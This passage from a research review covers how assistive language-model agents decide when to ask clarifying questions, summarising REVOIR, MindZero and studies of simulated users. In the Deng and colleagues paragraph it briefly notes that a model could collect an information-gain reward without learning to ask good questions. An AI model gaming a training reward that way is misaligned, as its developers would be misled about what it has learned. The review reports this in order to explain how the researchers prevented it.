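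Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, treat this as an assistance game with a fixed model of the user. They note that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals written in ordinary language. Their method, REVOIR, needs no training and has a language model do each part of the calculation:

1. The model suggests a few interpretations of the request and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores serve as the belief.
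2. It suggests several questions. For each one, it simulates the user's answers under different interpretations, updates the belief and estimates how good the assistant's next action would then be.
3. It subtracts the cost to the user of reading and answering the question. The assistant asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting now.

Unlike QMDP, REVOIR accounts for the value of an answer, so it would ask in the serving example, where the right dish adds 10 to the reward and each question subtracts 3. But it calculates that value as if the agent will act straight after the answer, so it can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose there are four equally likely dishes and each question rules out half of them. The expected reward is 2.5 for serving immediately, 5 − 3 = 2 for asking one question first, and 10 − 6 = 4 for asking two. REVOIR would serve immediately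 because it compares only the first two options.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to draw on, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Even an assistant that always asked did about 6 points worse than REVOIR. In a second test, the assistant had to answer ambiguous questions. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked less, because answering was also a way to find out what they meant. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions when they had more time to reason, and this didn't reliably improve their answers.

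All the users in these tests were language models. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR a different user model from the one they tested it with, but they left tests with real users to future work.

*MindZero* (2026) tested its assistant with people, though only 12 of them. Like AssistanceZero, it separates inferring the goal from choosing how to help. Participants did household tasks in a simulation while the assistant tried to infer their goals and help. With a small language model making the inferences, the assistant sped them up by 2.6% before training and 19.7% after. With the larger Gemini-3-Flash, it sped them up by 23.4%. The standard errors are about 6 points, so the last two figures are not clearly different.

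### Simulated users who explain too much

Using a language model to play the human is convenient, but it again raises the question of which human the assistant is preparing for. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 service tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave complete information earlier and seldom objected to the assistant's mistakes, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. On an index of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76 out of 100, while different groups of people scored about 93 when compared with each other. More capable language models were not reliably more realistic.

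In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of simulated user affects the assistant trained with it. They trained copies of the same small model with different simulated users, including a language model told to play a user and a model trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Then 283 people compared the assistants on writing tasks. Training with the role-playing user brought no detectable benefit, as people preferred the resulting assistant over the untrained one 50.6% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with the imitation of real users over the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and over the one trained with the role-playing user 57.3% of the time.

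Suh and colleagues also swapped the simulated users after training. Language models scored the resulting conversations out of 100:

| Assistant trained with | Tested with role-playing user | Tested with imitation of real users |
|---|---|---|
| role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| imitation of real users | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The assistant trained with the less forthcoming user did well with both users, while the one trained with the clearer user did well only with that user. Milli and Dragan's ranking has the same asymmetry, although these simulated users aren't exactly their literal and pedagogic humans. Making the imitation model larger helped, but making the role-playing language model larger didn't. Suh and colleagues add that a simulated user has to stay realistic as the assistant changes during training, which is the same problem as with the fixed human model.

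A simulated user that explains too much can also stop the assistant from learning to ask good questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded a model for questions whose answers made the user's true goal more probable. If the simulated user revealed the goal in reply to any vague question, the model could earn the reward without learning what to ask. They therefore trained it with a stricter simulated user that gave details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. The resulting model raised the success rate of five assistants by 3.7% on average.

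Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Every User Says It All* that making the simulated user less informative isn't enough. They replaced some sentences in a simulated user's replies with a marker indicating that the assistant hadn't heard them. The user didn't know which sentences had been lost, so she could be wrong about what the assistant knew, whereas joint planning assumes she never is.

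An assistant trained with clear users succeeded on 54% of a set of shopping tasks, but on 41% when 40% of the user's sentences were hidden. An assistant trained with that share of sentences hidden succeeded on only 39% under the same conditions. Telling assistants that replies might be incomplete made them ask about five times as often after a gap, but they succeeded about as often as before.

Bao and colleagues made training with unclear users more useful by having the assistant write down, before each action, what the task required, what was still missing and what it had already tried. The training algorithm then compared different choices made in the same situation by the outcomes of their conversations. It could therefore give a useful question more credit than a repeated failed search in the same conversation, whereas the standard algorithm gives both the same credit. On booking tasks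 with 40% of sentences hidden, this raised their smaller model's success rate from 72% to 77%. With users whose replies arrived complete, its success rate rose from 79% to 84%.
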